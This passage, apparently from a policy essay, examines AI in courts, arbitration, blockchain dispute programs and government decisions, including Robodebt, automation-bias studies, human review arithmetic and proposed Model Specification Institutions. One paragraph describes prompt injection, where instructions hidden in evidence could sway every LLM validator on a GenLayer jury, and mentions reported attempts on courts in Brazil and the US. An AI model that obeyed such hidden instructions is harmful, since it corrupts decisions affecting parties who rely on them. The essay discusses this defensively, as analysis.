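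The classification depends on a system's intended use, but a judge might paste a case file into a general chatbot whose developer may never have intended it for courts. Under the Act, whoever changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the supplier's duties. A court that adopted a chatbot for legal analysis might therefore owe duties designed for a software company, though a single judge experimenting in her office would be hard to detect.

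China's courts have gone much further in building AI into everyday work. In December 2022, the Supreme People's Court issued opinions calling for AI support at every stage of a case by 2030. They list tools that review evidence, suggest statutes and similar past cases, and help draft legal documents. But AI may not decide in a judge's place, however advanced the technology becomes. AI output is only a reference, and the judge remains responsible. Users may decline AI help or stop using it at any time.

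One tool on the list complicates this, because the opinions endorse software that warns when a judgment deviates from similar cases. They place it among the tools for managing courts, along with automatic checks for irregular conduct. A judge who departs from the usual result may have an excellent reason, such as the tenant's stay in hospital. But if her superiors see the warning and ask her to explain herself, following the pattern becomes easier. The decision is still legally hers, but the software has influenced it without drafting any of the judgment. A rule based only on who signed the judgment wouldn't detect this influence.

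### Arbitration with an AI draft

Parties to an arbitration can agree to give AI a larger role. Since November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers private arbitrations, has offered an AI-led procedure for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026) describes these disputes as low-value. *Could AI Adjudicators Become A Reality?* (2026), by the UK law firm Brodies, sets out the steps in the procedure.

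Suppose a roofer claims $20,000 for a finished roof, and the owner refuses to pay because it leaks. The roofer files a brief overview of the issues, and the owner has ten business days to file a brief response. Each side then submits its full case, with documents and legal authorities. The AI system identifies the main issues and summarises each side's position. Each side checks the summary of its own submissions and corrects any mistakes. The system then drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews and corrects before issuing the final award.

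Letting the parties check the summaries is a good feature. If the system has missed the roofer's argument that the owner insisted on cheaper materials, the roofer can restore it before anything depends on the summary. Few courts let litigants see how the judge has understood their arguments before the ruling. But an accurate summary doesn't guarantee that the draft gives the argument any weight, and the parties don't comment on the draft.

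The arbitrator's review therefore matters most, but a thorough review reduces the time saved. The arbitrator can read everything the parties submitted, but doing so and thinking the case through is most of the work of an ordinary arbitration. Reading only the draft saves far more time but means relying on the system's account of what the dispute is about. Brodies considers letting parties respond to an AI draft before the human decides, and notes that they would then argue the same issues twice, which would use up some of the saving.

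To judge the procedure, a prospective user would want to know its total cost per case and how often arbitrators change the result in the draft. If arbitrators changed one result in 50, the drafts might be very good, or the arbitrators might be deferring to them. Giving some arbitrators the same files without the draft would help to show which explanation is right.

The system would be hard to copy elsewhere. The AAA says it trained the model on more than 1,500 construction awards. In the UK, construction disputes often go to adjudication, a fast procedure whose decisions bind the parties until a court or arbitrator finally settles the dispute. Those decisions are confidential, and no single institution holds a comparable collection. Published court judgments are a poor substitute because they mostly leave out the evidence, so a model couldn't learn from them how to assess it.

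### When a court can refuse an award

A Mondaq article compares guidelines from five arbitral bodies and finds that they all forbid arbitrators to delegate the decision to AI. The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center's guidelines bar them from delegating "any part of their personal mandate". The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which administers many international arbitrations, is preparing its own protocol. *ICC AI Protocol Seeks To Preserve Arbitrators' Authority* (Bolado, December 2026) reports that, according to a task force member, the protocol would let arbitrators use AI for efficiency while keeping their mandate to decide.

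Guidelines like these aren't law, but courts can reach a similar result through the New York Convention, the treaty under which countries enforce each other's arbitral awards. Article V(1)(d) lets a court refuse enforcement if the tribunal's composition or the procedure didn't match what the parties agreed. If two companies appoint a particular engineer to decide their dispute and she has a chatbot decide it, the losing company can object that it never agreed to have a chatbot decide.

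The same article protects an AI-assisted award if the parties agreed to the use of AI. The roofer and the owner accepted a draft by an AI system and a review by a human, so an arbitrator who signs the draft unread is not following their agreement, while one who reviews it first is. But under Article V(2)(b), a court can still refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with its own country's public policy, whatever the parties agreed. The Mondaq article suggests that this could happen in countries where arbitrators must be natural persons.

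In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, decided in April 2026, a Canadian court applying Québec law annulled an arbitrator's award over the use of AI. The arbitrator had dismissed a claim for unpaid healthcare fees because it came too late. His award relied on case law and legal commentary that didn't exist. The claimants argued that he must have used AI to write it and had delegated part of his decision.

Arbitration law doesn't allow a court to annul an award for bad legal reasoning, so the Québec Superior Court treated the fake authorities as evidence about the procedure. It held that parties choose an arbitrator personally, and that he must give them reasons and keep his deliberations confidential. Delegating the decision breached the procedure the parties had agreed on, so the court annulled the award.

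Fake citations may not show that an arbitrator delegated the decision. The same citations could appear if he read the file, decided that the claim was late, and only then asked a chatbot to write up his reasons. Dutch judges were stricter about proof in the *Yukos* case, where Russia claimed that an assistant had done the arbitrators' work. The Hague Court of Appeal assumed that the assistant had drafted significant parts of the awards, but upheld them because nobody had shown that he took part in the decision.

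Milo was once such an assistant. As a trainee lawyer in 1999, he wrote the first draft of an award from the arbitrator's views and directions. The losing company went to court when it found out, but South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award because the parties had agreed to his help. The court said the question was whether the arbitrator "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues". That test works equally well for software. It is easier to meet if the arbitrator records a view before seeing any draft, and that record would also give a court better evidence than citations.

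### Contracts that software enforces

GenLayer, a company that builds blockchain software, offers what it calls an Internet Court. A blockchain is a shared record maintained by many computers, and programs on it can hold money and release it when a condition is met. Suppose the retailer and a supplier put $2,000 into such a program, to be paid to the supplier when it delivers goods of reasonable quality. If they disagree about the quality, five computers on the network, called validators, examine the evidence, each consulting an LLM. Their verdict determines who gets the money, and either party can appeal to a larger jury of validators.

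The authority here still comes from an agreement, as in arbitration, but the program pays the winner without going through a court. In arbitration, a winner whose opponent refuses to pay has to ask a court for help, and the court can then check for fraud, delegation or an unfair procedure. Here, if something went wrong, the loser has to find the other party, who may be abroad or anonymous, and sue to get the money back. GenLayer's figures for the volume of disputes are the company's own claims, and a high volume wouldn't show that losing parties had accepted the results as fair, since many might have had no other way to resolve their dispute.

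GenLayer appeals to Condorcet's jury theorem to explain why several validators are better than one. The theorem, from the 18th century, concerns a group voting on a question with a right answer. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, a majority is more reliable than a single voter and becomes more so as the group grows. With validators that are each right 80% of the time, a majority of five is right 94% of the time:

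0.8⁵ + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 10(0.8³)(0.2²) ≈ 0.94

For a jury of 11, the figure is about 99%.

The assumption that the models err independently is the weak point, because LLMs learn from much of the same text. Suppose that in 15% of disputes, something in the evidence misleads every model into the same wrong answer. In the rest, each model is right 94% of the time, so its overall accuracy is still 80%. A majority of five is now right just under 85% of the time. No larger jury can exceed 85%, so an appeal would cost more and change almost no outcomes.

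*Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) provides some evidence about when models might err together. In the study, people and LLMs predicted a hidden negotiated term in real contracts from the rest of the text. The models were right 88% of the time and experienced lawyers 59%, but the models' accuracy fell to about 60% where the parties had agreed on something unusual. Differently trained models also repeatedly gave the same answer. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work, and shared expectations are a likely source of shared mistakes. The direct test of independence would be to measure how often the models agree when they are wrong.

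Larger juries can even be less accurate. If a contract is unusual enough that each model has only a 40% chance of reading it correctly, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of 11 about 25%, even if the models' errors are fully independent. If appeals went to larger juries, a party relying on the correct but unusual reading would be more likely to lose on appeal. The theorem also doesn't apply where "reasonable quality" has no settled meaning, because it assumes that there is a right answer.

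Deliberate manipulation can also produce shared errors. Brodies describes prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to an AI system inside a document, and reports attempts to influence court proceedings this way in Brazil and the United States. Because every validator reads the same evidence, an instruction that works on several popular models could manipulate a whole jury. Using models from different developers would reduce the risk only as far as their weaknesses differ.

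Parties can also consult a model without making its answer binding. Arbel and Hoffman propose "Choice of Model" clauses, in which the parties agree in advance which model should predict a missing term. Under their proposal, courts would weigh the prediction as ordinary evidence that either side could contest. Before any money was paid, a party could tell the judge that an unusual term was deliberate.

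### A cheap decision or none

The best argument for AI adjudication is that, for many people, the realistic alternative is no decision at all. Comparing the software with a careful judge who has read the whole file overlooks these people. Williams cites a finding that low-income Americans don't get enough help with 92% of their civil legal problems. That figure covers legal help in general, so much of the gap is in advice and paperwork, which AI can provide without deciding anything. But advice is worth less if the hearing itself costs too much or comes too late.

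Suppose a supplier has a valid $2,000 claim against a retailer, but pursuing it in court would cost $2,500 that the supplier can't recover. The supplier gives up, and the retailer learns that it can safely ignore small debts. If an AI tribunal charges $200 and wrongly rejects one valid claim in five, the supplier can expect to gain 0.8 × $2,000 − $200 = $1,400 by filing. That is much better than giving up, even though the tribunal's error rate would be embarrassing for a court. Speed also matters, because a small firm can go bankrupt waiting for money it is owed.

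Wrongly upheld claims limit this argument. If the same tribunal upholds one unfounded claim in five, anybody can file an invented $2,000 claim for $200 and expect a profit of 0.2 × $2,000 − $200 = $200. The expense of going to court used to deter such claims along with the valid ones. A cheap tribunal must therefore reliably reject unfounded claims or make the people who file them pay. Otherwise, whoever is easiest to sue will bear the costs that the supplier escaped.

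One argument for a human decision-maker is that models have so far been rigid where a harsh rule might be softened. A stronger argument, which would hold even if models improved, is that a court can take someone's home or children without her consent, and a person with public authority should answer for doing so. Opperman lists accountability among the reasons why judges may not outsource their reasoning, and Webber Wentzel reads the right to a hearing as requiring that "a person is listening". There is also a danger that AI tribunals would handle only small claims, so that only people with large claims would get a human judge.

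That danger is real, but people with small claims already get worse treatment, and keeping AI out does not help them. Much depends on whether they have a choice. If the supplier accepted the retailer's standard terms because it had no other customer, its consent to a clause sending every dispute to an AI tribunal would be very weak. Its consent would be stronger if it accepted an offer made after the dispute arose, when it could still afford to go to court.

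It also matters whether the harm from a wrong decision can be undone. If a tribunal wrongly awards $2,000, someone can later order the money repaid, and UK construction adjudication already works on that basis. But a tenant who is wrongly evicted can't get back the months she spent without a home. A government that wanted to try AI adjudication could begin with modest money claims between businesses that both chose it, and keep evictions and custody cases with judges. If judges used the time saved for those cases, tenants might get longer hearings than they do now.

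## Human review, appeal and the oversight of public decisions

Under most proposals to use AI in public decisions, a person would check the result, as the arbitrator does with the AAA's drafts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard that every legal regime relies on. The value of that oversight depends on how often reviewers catch mistakes and how often they make new ones.

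### What a reviewer adds

In an invented example, an agency's software decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 500 (5%) wrong. Officials review every decision and correct 300 (60%) of the wrong ones, leaving 200. They also wrongly overturn 285 (3%) of the 9,500 right ones. Review therefore reduces the total number of errors from 500 to 485.

Right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to one, so even a low rate of false alarms produces almost as many errors as the reviewers remove. With these reviewers, checking every decision reduces errors only if the software gets more than about 4.8% of them wrong (0.03 / 0.63). If the agency bought better software that got only 2% wrong, the same officials would correct 120 of its 200 errors but add 294 new ones, leaving 374 errors instead of the 200 there would be without review.

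The total also doesn't show who bears the errors. If the software's mistakes are all refusals of valid claims, and the reviewers' mistakes are all payments to people who don't qualify, then 300 people get money they need and the public pays for 285 mistakes, an exchange many people would accept.

Reviewers reduce errors more when wrong decisions make up a larger share of the cases they see. Suppose they review only appeals, and that 400 of the 500 people with wrong decisions appeal, along with 950 of the people with right ones. The reviewers correct 240 errors and add about 29, which leaves 289, and they read 1,350 files instead of 10,000. The gain depends on how many people with wrong decisions appeal. If only 25 of the 500 appealed, and nobody else did, the total would again be 485 errors.

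*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines debt cases in the Superior Court of Los Angeles, where only 6% of defendants respond. If a defendant doesn't respond, the company that bought the debt can ask for a default judgment, which is a win without a contest. Court attorneys check these requests against more than a dozen legal requirements. They have about four minutes for each file, which averages about 55 pages.

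Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a claim brought too late, and another 10% should have ended in a smaller award. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had granted every one, including six with defects of the most serious kind. No AI was involved. A human check that approves every request avoids wrongful rejections but corrects no errors.

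### Whether people defer to the machine

Adding AI advice to a check like this could make it better or worse. The usual worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. Ben Green's 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* surveyed 41 policies that relied on human overseers. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore help agencies justify using faulty tools. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

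Later research on judges has found little blind deference. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed studies of the risk scores that American judges see when they decide on bail or sentences. The best evidence comes from a randomized trial with 1,891 cases, in which judges saw a score for some defendants and not for others. They followed its recommendation 70% of the time. That figure alone is weak evidence of deference, because judges would often have made the same decision unaided. Comparing the two groups is more informative, and it showed no significant difference in how often judges released people who went on to reoffend or restricted people who didn't.

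Judges in other studies also overrode the scores often, and in Virginia the scores' influence declined over time. Whether overriding helps depends on the judge, so a policy that lets every judge override the score allows both good and bad overrides. In one study of 62 judges, a minority did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of facts it didn't have, such as aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, though such addresses predicted little.

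Risk scores may affect sentencing more than bail. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study of over 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. Judges who relied on the scores imposed markedly less jail time, but appeared to discriminate against Black offenders. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a similar earlier finding, that judges departed from the scores in ways that lengthened Black defendants' sentences. If so, the judges would be adding the bias that the software was supposed to remove.

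These results may not carry over to LLMs, whose recommendations, unlike risk scores, can come with several paragraphs of argument. Some of the best evidence on LLMs comes from Worledge and colleagues, who built an assistant that searches a debt file for passages relevant to each requirement, checks that each quotation appears in the file, and only then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with the quotations attached. A reviewer can check the passage without knowing how the model produced its recommendation, which avoids much of the problem of unfaithful explanations.

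In a test of the AI assistant, 66 law students had 80 minutes of training and up to ten minutes a case. Students with the assistant judged the average requirement correctly about 5 percentage points more often and took about a quarter less time. The figures for the most serious defects closely resemble those in the invented example. In 204 reviews without AI, the students rejected about eight of the 11 fatally defective cases and about 35 of the 193 that had no such defect. With the assistant, they rejected about nine of the 11 and only about 17 of the others, so most of the gain came from fewer false alarms.

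The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they sometimes accepted wrong recommendations where unaided students got the answer right. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were 1 to 3 points more accurate than the assistant alone, and on the seventh they were 2 points less accurate. Worledge and colleagues didn't find these differences statistically significant. The case for keeping a person in this process therefore rests more on who should answer for the judgment than on accuracy. It is also unclear how real court staff would compare, since they have more experience than the students but less time.

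In the largest test with working judges, *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan into three groups. One got an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training in using it, another got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course. Judges with the specific training used the assistant about four times as much as those given the assistant and the general course. A district with the median level of exposure to these judges resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%.

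Most of the judges' requests were for legal research or help with writing. But Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) found that roughly a fifth of the prompts involved "substantial AI delegation", in which judges asked what the best decision was or had the tool write reasoning with little input from them. Training reduced this proportion. The figure counts prompts rather than cases, and a judge who asks for an answer may still reject it. Even so, the proportion is far higher than in a survey of American judges, where only a handful said they used AI to make decisions, though judges can misstate their AI use more easily in a survey than in chat logs.

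AI can also entrench a mistake that began with the judge. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman cite a study of a court in Shenzhen, China, where judges decided who should win and then had an LLM write the justification. The LLM's arguments always supported the judge's initial view, which made errors in the arguments easy to overlook. Although the judges weren't deferring to the LLM, they lost the chance to discover, by writing the justification themselves, that their view didn't hold up. Nielsen and colleagues also suspect that judges turn to chatbots mostly in hard cases, where the answers are least reliable and a single confident reply can anchor the judge's thinking.

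*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several known measures that make review more than a formality. The reviewer records her own judgment before she sees the recommendation. She gives reasons whether she agrees or disagrees, because agreeing would be less work if only disagreement required an explanation. The agency keeps her workload low enough for her to think, and audits a sample of her agreements for rubber-stamping. An agency could test whether these measures work by including some recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many of them the reviewers catch.

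### The same mistake everywhere

Individual reviewers see one case at a time, so they can't easily notice a mistake repeated across many cases. Suppose the law excuses tenants who pay late because they are in hospital, and 50 judges each hear two such cases a year. If ten of the judges misread the law, they wrongly evict 20 of the 100 tenants. A single model replacing all 50 judges would wrongly evict nobody if it read the law correctly, but it would wrongly evict all 100 tenants if it misread the law.

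More wrong evictions may not lead to more appeals or a faster correction, because people appeal when they think they can win. If 5% of wrongly evicted tenants appeal in both cases, the ten human judges' decisions lead to one appeal a year and the model's lead to five, but the rate may be lower with the model. With 50 judges, the tenant's lawyer can point to 80 decisions that went the other way, and an appeal court that sees judges disagreeing has a reason to settle the question. With the model, every earlier tenant in her position lost, so a sensible lawyer may advise her not to spend money on an appeal. If the appeal judges' clerks consult the same model, its answer may be that the decision was right.

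A low appeal rate is weak evidence of quality. Mehmood and colleagues found that appeals fell slightly where more judges had JudgeGPT, and they take this as a sign that faster work didn't mean worse decisions. That may well be right, but they also found some improvement in the writing, and a losing party might be less inclined to appeal against a more polished judgment whether or not it was correct.

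Sileno (2024), in *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!*, warns of a related danger in standard ways of turning law into code. A strong central standard can spread the same errors to everyone who adopts it, and it lets each of them deny responsibility by saying they only followed the standard. An agency that uses the same model as every other agency has a similar excuse.

One remedy is to check decisions that nobody has challenged. If the 100 hospital cases are among 10,000 evictions, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The reviewers have to work out the law without asking the model, or they will repeat its mistake. Once they find the error, correcting one model is easier than correcting ten judges, provided that someone also revisits the cases of tenants who have already lost their homes.

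### What makes people accept a decision

An institution may care more about whether people accept its decisions than about how many errors it makes. For *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked members of the American public to read about legal proceedings led by a human or an AI judge and rate their fairness. Participants rated the human judge as fairer. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing, and when people could interpret its decision. An AI judge that offered both could seem about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. People evidently cared whether the judge had considered the case thoroughly, as well as whether the judge was human.

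*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Each decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who had looked at the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. This mixed procedure closed the fairness gap between human and algorithmic decisions, even when the human hardly scrutinized the recommendation. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

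An agency could thus make its decisions seem as fair as a human judge's by adding an official who changes almost nothing. Chen and colleagues call this risk "human-washing". In the invented example, review removes 15 errors out of 500, yet it might remove most of the public's objections. The decisions would then seem legitimate without having the standing to justify it, because people who knew how little the official did might well stop accepting them. The participants were also judging other people's cases, and a tenant who has just lost her home may ask more questions than they did about how long the official spent on her file.

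The ratings also don't show whether a hearing could change the result. If the model can't take the tenant's stay in hospital into account, letting her mention it will only make the procedure look fairer.

### Robodebt

One of the best-documented failures of automated public decision-making involved no AI. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated system to find people it believed had been overpaid welfare benefits. The system, which became known as Robodebt, used a method simple enough to do by hand.

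Benefits for students and the unemployed depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The tax office had employers' figures for longer periods, usually a whole year. The system spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the two didn't match, it sent a letter asking the person to explain the difference. If the person didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that might be years old, it treated the average as her real income and calculated a debt.

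Suppose, with simplified figures, that a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year. For the other half she earns nothing and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. She reports all of this correctly. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. The system averages her yearly income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight, which would entitle her to only A$50. It therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed and bills her A$5,850, although she owes nothing. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings, and people who claim these benefits often move in and out of work.

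Officials had previously looked into about 20,000 mismatches a year and could ask employers for records. The new system sent as many as 20,000 letters a week. It removed the human check and left the people who received the letters to do the checking. According to the Federal Court judgment that approved a settlement in 2021, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

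A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported in 2023 on why this had lasted so long. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging didn't fit the law, but the government went ahead without changing the law. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an average didn't prove a debt, and he ruled the same way in other cases. But decisions at that level of the tribunal were unpublished and applied only to the case at hand. The department accepted its losses and went on averaging other people's income. If it had appealed, a higher level of the tribunal would have given a public ruling.

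The national ombudsman investigated in 2017 and recommended clearer letters and better support, but did not settle whether the debts were lawful. When a nurse, Madeleine Masterton, took the government to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with little to decide. In November 2019, the government conceded in a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, that her debt had no valid basis, and it stopped relying on averages alone. It announced refunds in May 2020, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

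People who reached the tribunal with this argument could win throughout, but for years nobody could turn a win into a change in the rule. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), which draws on interviews about cities' use of algorithms, observes that a court's ruling on one municipal decision is implicitly also a ruling on how the model works. The department avoided this implication by treating each loss as if it concerned only one person. Online appeal forms can have a similar effect. Some services in the interviews had built forms that either speed up appeals or keep people out of the formal procedure altogether. A motorist may be glad to have her fine cancelled in five minutes through such a form, but a judge will then not examine the camera.

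### AI as a help to overseers

Government is also hard to oversee because it produces so much material to read. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, gives the example of a recent American rule on fine particles in the air. Changing one number took three years, drew about 700,000 public comments and required a 200-page explanation. He argues that agencies need expertise to deal with complicated problems, but that this expertise makes them hard for courts, Congress and the public to supervise. Requiring more records and procedures makes each decision easier to review but makes the whole system slower and harder to follow.

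Caputo thinks AI could ease this conflict by making government "scrutable", meaning that outsiders should be able to understand the reasons, evidence and trade-offs behind a decision and identify who is responsible for it. An agency might use AI to process claims or comments, and a court might use it to find the assumptions the agency's conclusion depends on. Federal agencies already reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact.

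He proposes three legal changes. An agency would keep a dossier on each AI system, recording its purpose, how the agency tested and monitors it, and which version was in use. A "material-model-change trigger" would determine when an update to the system amounts to amending the rule it applies, in which case the agency would have to follow the procedure for changing a rule. Courts would base their deference to an agency less on its expertise and more on whether it has audited its system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy.

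The trigger is the most original of these, and Robodebt shows why it might matter. Replacing an official's inquiries with an average changed who owed money, even though the benefit rules stayed the same. Under such a requirement, an agency would have had to defend that change in public before it sent the first letter. A dossier would also have given people something to cite, but only if they could obtain it.

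Deferring to audits seems riskier. An audit that checked whether Robodebt had divided by 26 correctly would have found almost no errors. Someone has to decide what an audit should test, and setting a fairness standard means choosing between measures that can't all be met at once.

Caputo's design leaves choices like these to people. AI supplies the overseers with material, but Congress still makes policy, courts rule on whether an agency acted lawfully, and an identifiable official answers for the decision. A model can show that an air-quality limit rests on a particular estimate of deaths from heart disease, but it can't settle how much the public should pay to prevent those deaths. Caputo also raises the more speculative possibility that better methods of inspecting AI systems could let courts verify the substance of an agency's reasoning as well as its paperwork.

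In American rulemaking, an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments from anyone, and must respond to the significant ones. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. They used LLMs to extract the claims and match them to the parts of each rule, and people checked samples of the results. Agencies took wording directly from 26% of the comments matched to newly added provisions. At least seven agencies already use AI to help analyse comments.

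Spangher and colleagues then asked LLMs how proposed rules should change, and compared the answers with what people had written. Only 18% to 30% of the models' feedback matched a real comment. The models criticized proposals in general terms, with fewer citations and without the first-hand experience that people brought. A low match rate isn't necessarily a fault, because a model might raise a good point that nobody else had thought of. It is more troubling that most of the models agreed most with government commenters (up to 68% of their claims) and least with labour unions (as little as 26%). Telling a model to answer as a particular kind of person didn't fix this.

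Spangher and colleagues tested models that wrote feedback, and a model that only summarises other people's comments might be more even-handed. Their finding is still directly relevant to the risk of shared error. If most models share a bias, a court that checks an agency's AI summary with another company's model may find that the two agree, even though both may have played down the same union's objection. A better check would be to plant comments with known content from each kind of group and see which ones appear in the summary.

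### Humans as the higher court

Sileno proposes that humans should relate to automated systems as higher courts relate to lower ones. He assumes that any formal version of the law will have gaps and mistakes, much as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield assume about reward functions. He therefore argues that designers should build in ways for people with the right authority to intervene, instead of trying to perfect the system in advance.

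Sileno distinguishes appeals, which challenge a particular decision, from quashing or overruling, which challenges the process that produces the decisions. Robodebt allowed appeals but, until 2019, effectively lacked any means of challenging the process. Sileno also wants the technology to accommodate both, so that a higher authority's ruling becomes an input that can override the system's original instructions. Boer and Sileno, in *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, extend the point to groups of AI agents that divide up a task. Whoever designs such a system also decides who sees the evidence, who has to prove what, and who can contest the outcome, whether or not they think of these as legal questions.

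*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) examined public submissions on how people should be able to contest algorithmic decisions, and found that most borrowed the existing procedures for contesting human decisions. A few instead suggested building a way to contest decisions into the system itself.

But a higher court usually has more time for each case than the court below, hears argument from both sides, and often sits as a panel. Human reviewers of AI often lack these advantages. The attorney in Los Angeles has four minutes and hears only from the company that wants the money. A lower court's judge also reads the higher court's rulings and is expected to follow them in somewhat different cases. A model won't do this unless someone builds the ruling into it and tests the effect.

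Courts also review decisions only when somebody appeals. That is tolerable where most losing parties have lawyers, but few of the defendants in Los Angeles even reply. For decisions like these, human reviewers would have to select some cases themselves, as auditors do, and spend as much time on each as they would on an appeal.

Overruling must also apply to past decisions. An ordinary precedent mostly helps people whose cases come later, and decisions against those who lost under the old rule and didn't appeal often stand. There is less excuse for this with software, because an agency can use logs to find which decisions depended on the faulty step. A tribunal that finds such a step unlawful could have the power to suspend it and order the agency to identify and reopen every affected case. In Australia, Carney's tribunal could cancel a debt in 2017 but had no power to order such a search.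 After the government conceded, it searched its records and refunded hundreds of thousands of people, most of whom had never appealed.

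## Institutions that AI agents could consult for rulings

By the time a tribunal overturns a faulty rule, people have often lost money or a home. An AI agent could avoid some of these losses by finding out beforehand whether an action is acceptable, but it currently has nobody to ask. *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), an essay on the website of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, proposes Model Specification Institutions (MSIs) to answer such questions. The case of the retailer's agent and the unpaid judgment also comes from this essay.

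An MSI would be a classification institution that software agents could query while they worked. Nobody appears to have set one up. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists MSIs as a research topic and says it is unclear whether existing institutions will adapt fast enough to adopt such designs.

### From a panel of people to an answer

A retailers' trade association that wants its members' agents to resist political pressure when choosing suppliers would first need rules for selecting the people who will run its MSI. Hadfield and colleagues suggest bodies such as citizens' assemblies, expert panels, juries and oversight boards. Democratic procedures, not AI developers, would determine who serves on these bodies, much as the law governs how courts get their judges and jurors.

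The association's members discuss what they expect of agents and write a model specification, like those developers now write for their own models. The specification might include the norm that an agent must not choose or drop a supplier because of political pressure.

A norm that general leaves many cases open, so the MSI also produces labelled examples, each describing a situation, an action and whether the action complies. Dropping a supplier because the mayor dislikes its politics would be labelled a violation, while dropping it because the mayor pointed out a genuine safety recall might be labelled compliant. The MSI can train a reward model on the examples, and developers can use either the examples or the reward model to train their agents. Both would be public, so a supplier could roughly predict how any member's agent would treat it.

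Training can't cover every case, so the MSI also runs an online service. An agent unsure about an action sends the service a description and gets a classification back before it acts. For hard cases, the service can put the question to a human jury immediately or predict what such a jury would decide. Hadfield and colleagues say these predictions should be regularly grounded in real cases put before a jury.

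Retailers could choose whether to join this MSI. They might join because suppliers preferred to deal with members, or to reduce the work of supervising their agents. If a city or state didn't want to leave a matter to individual choice, it could require all agents to follow the law on it and set up a public MSI to help them. A public MSI could also confirm that a court order was valid, which would have helped the agent with the unpaid judgment.

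### A message from a local official

Suppose the agent reads an email in which a local official urges the retailer to stop buying from a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. Hadfield and colleagues think the agent might work out from the general norm against political pressure that it should keep the supplier. If it were still unsure, it could send the service the email, the supplier's record and the action it was considering. The service would rule that dropping the supplier is unacceptable.

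If the official instead accuses the supplier of unfair labour practices, the answer depends on whether a court or regulator has confirmed the accusation, and perhaps on whether people dispute the labour rules. The service could look up a court's finding, but it would need closely matching examples or a jury to judge an unproven accusation. If the official complains that the supplier insulted a wealthy resident, a jury would have to decide whether the insult broke a norm of civility that protects everyone, or whether the official wants special treatment for the rich.

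The answer also depends on what the agent includes in its query. If it left out the email and asked only whether it could replace a supplier that had delivered late twice, the service would probably approve. The agent could guard against this by repeating its choice of supplier with the email removed from its records. If it then kept the current supplier, the official's pressure had changed its decision.

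The supplier could correct a misleading description, but it may never learn that there was a query. Hadfield and Weingast derived a set of legal attributes that includes a chance to present evidence and arguments, but the proposal doesn't describe one for the person who stands to lose from an answer. A hearing before every answer would make the service too slow to be useful. A reasonable compromise would be to notify a supplier that loses a contract because of a ruling and let it take the case to a human jury.

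### Records about agents and the people they deal with

Hadfield and colleagues also want to adapt several kinds of record that already exist.

| | What exists | What an agent version would add | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Proof of a website's identity, which the issuer can revoke | Proof that an agent meets a standard of conduct | Whether the agent's next action is acceptable |
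| Agent registry | Companies' inventories of their own agents | A record linking each agent to a responsible person or company | Whether that person or company behaves well |
| Reputation record | Ratings of sellers and gig workers | Ratings of an agent's past dealings | Whether the raters' standards were fair |
| List of prohibited material | Digital fingerprints of known child abuse images | Lists for other uses, such as teaching materials that parents and teachers have approved | How to classify material that isn't on the list |

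None of these could have settled the query about the official. A certificate could show that the email came from the official's office, and a reputation record could show that the supplier delivers on time. But if the official's supporters had left bad reviews, the reputation record would make the political pressure look like a commercial reason.

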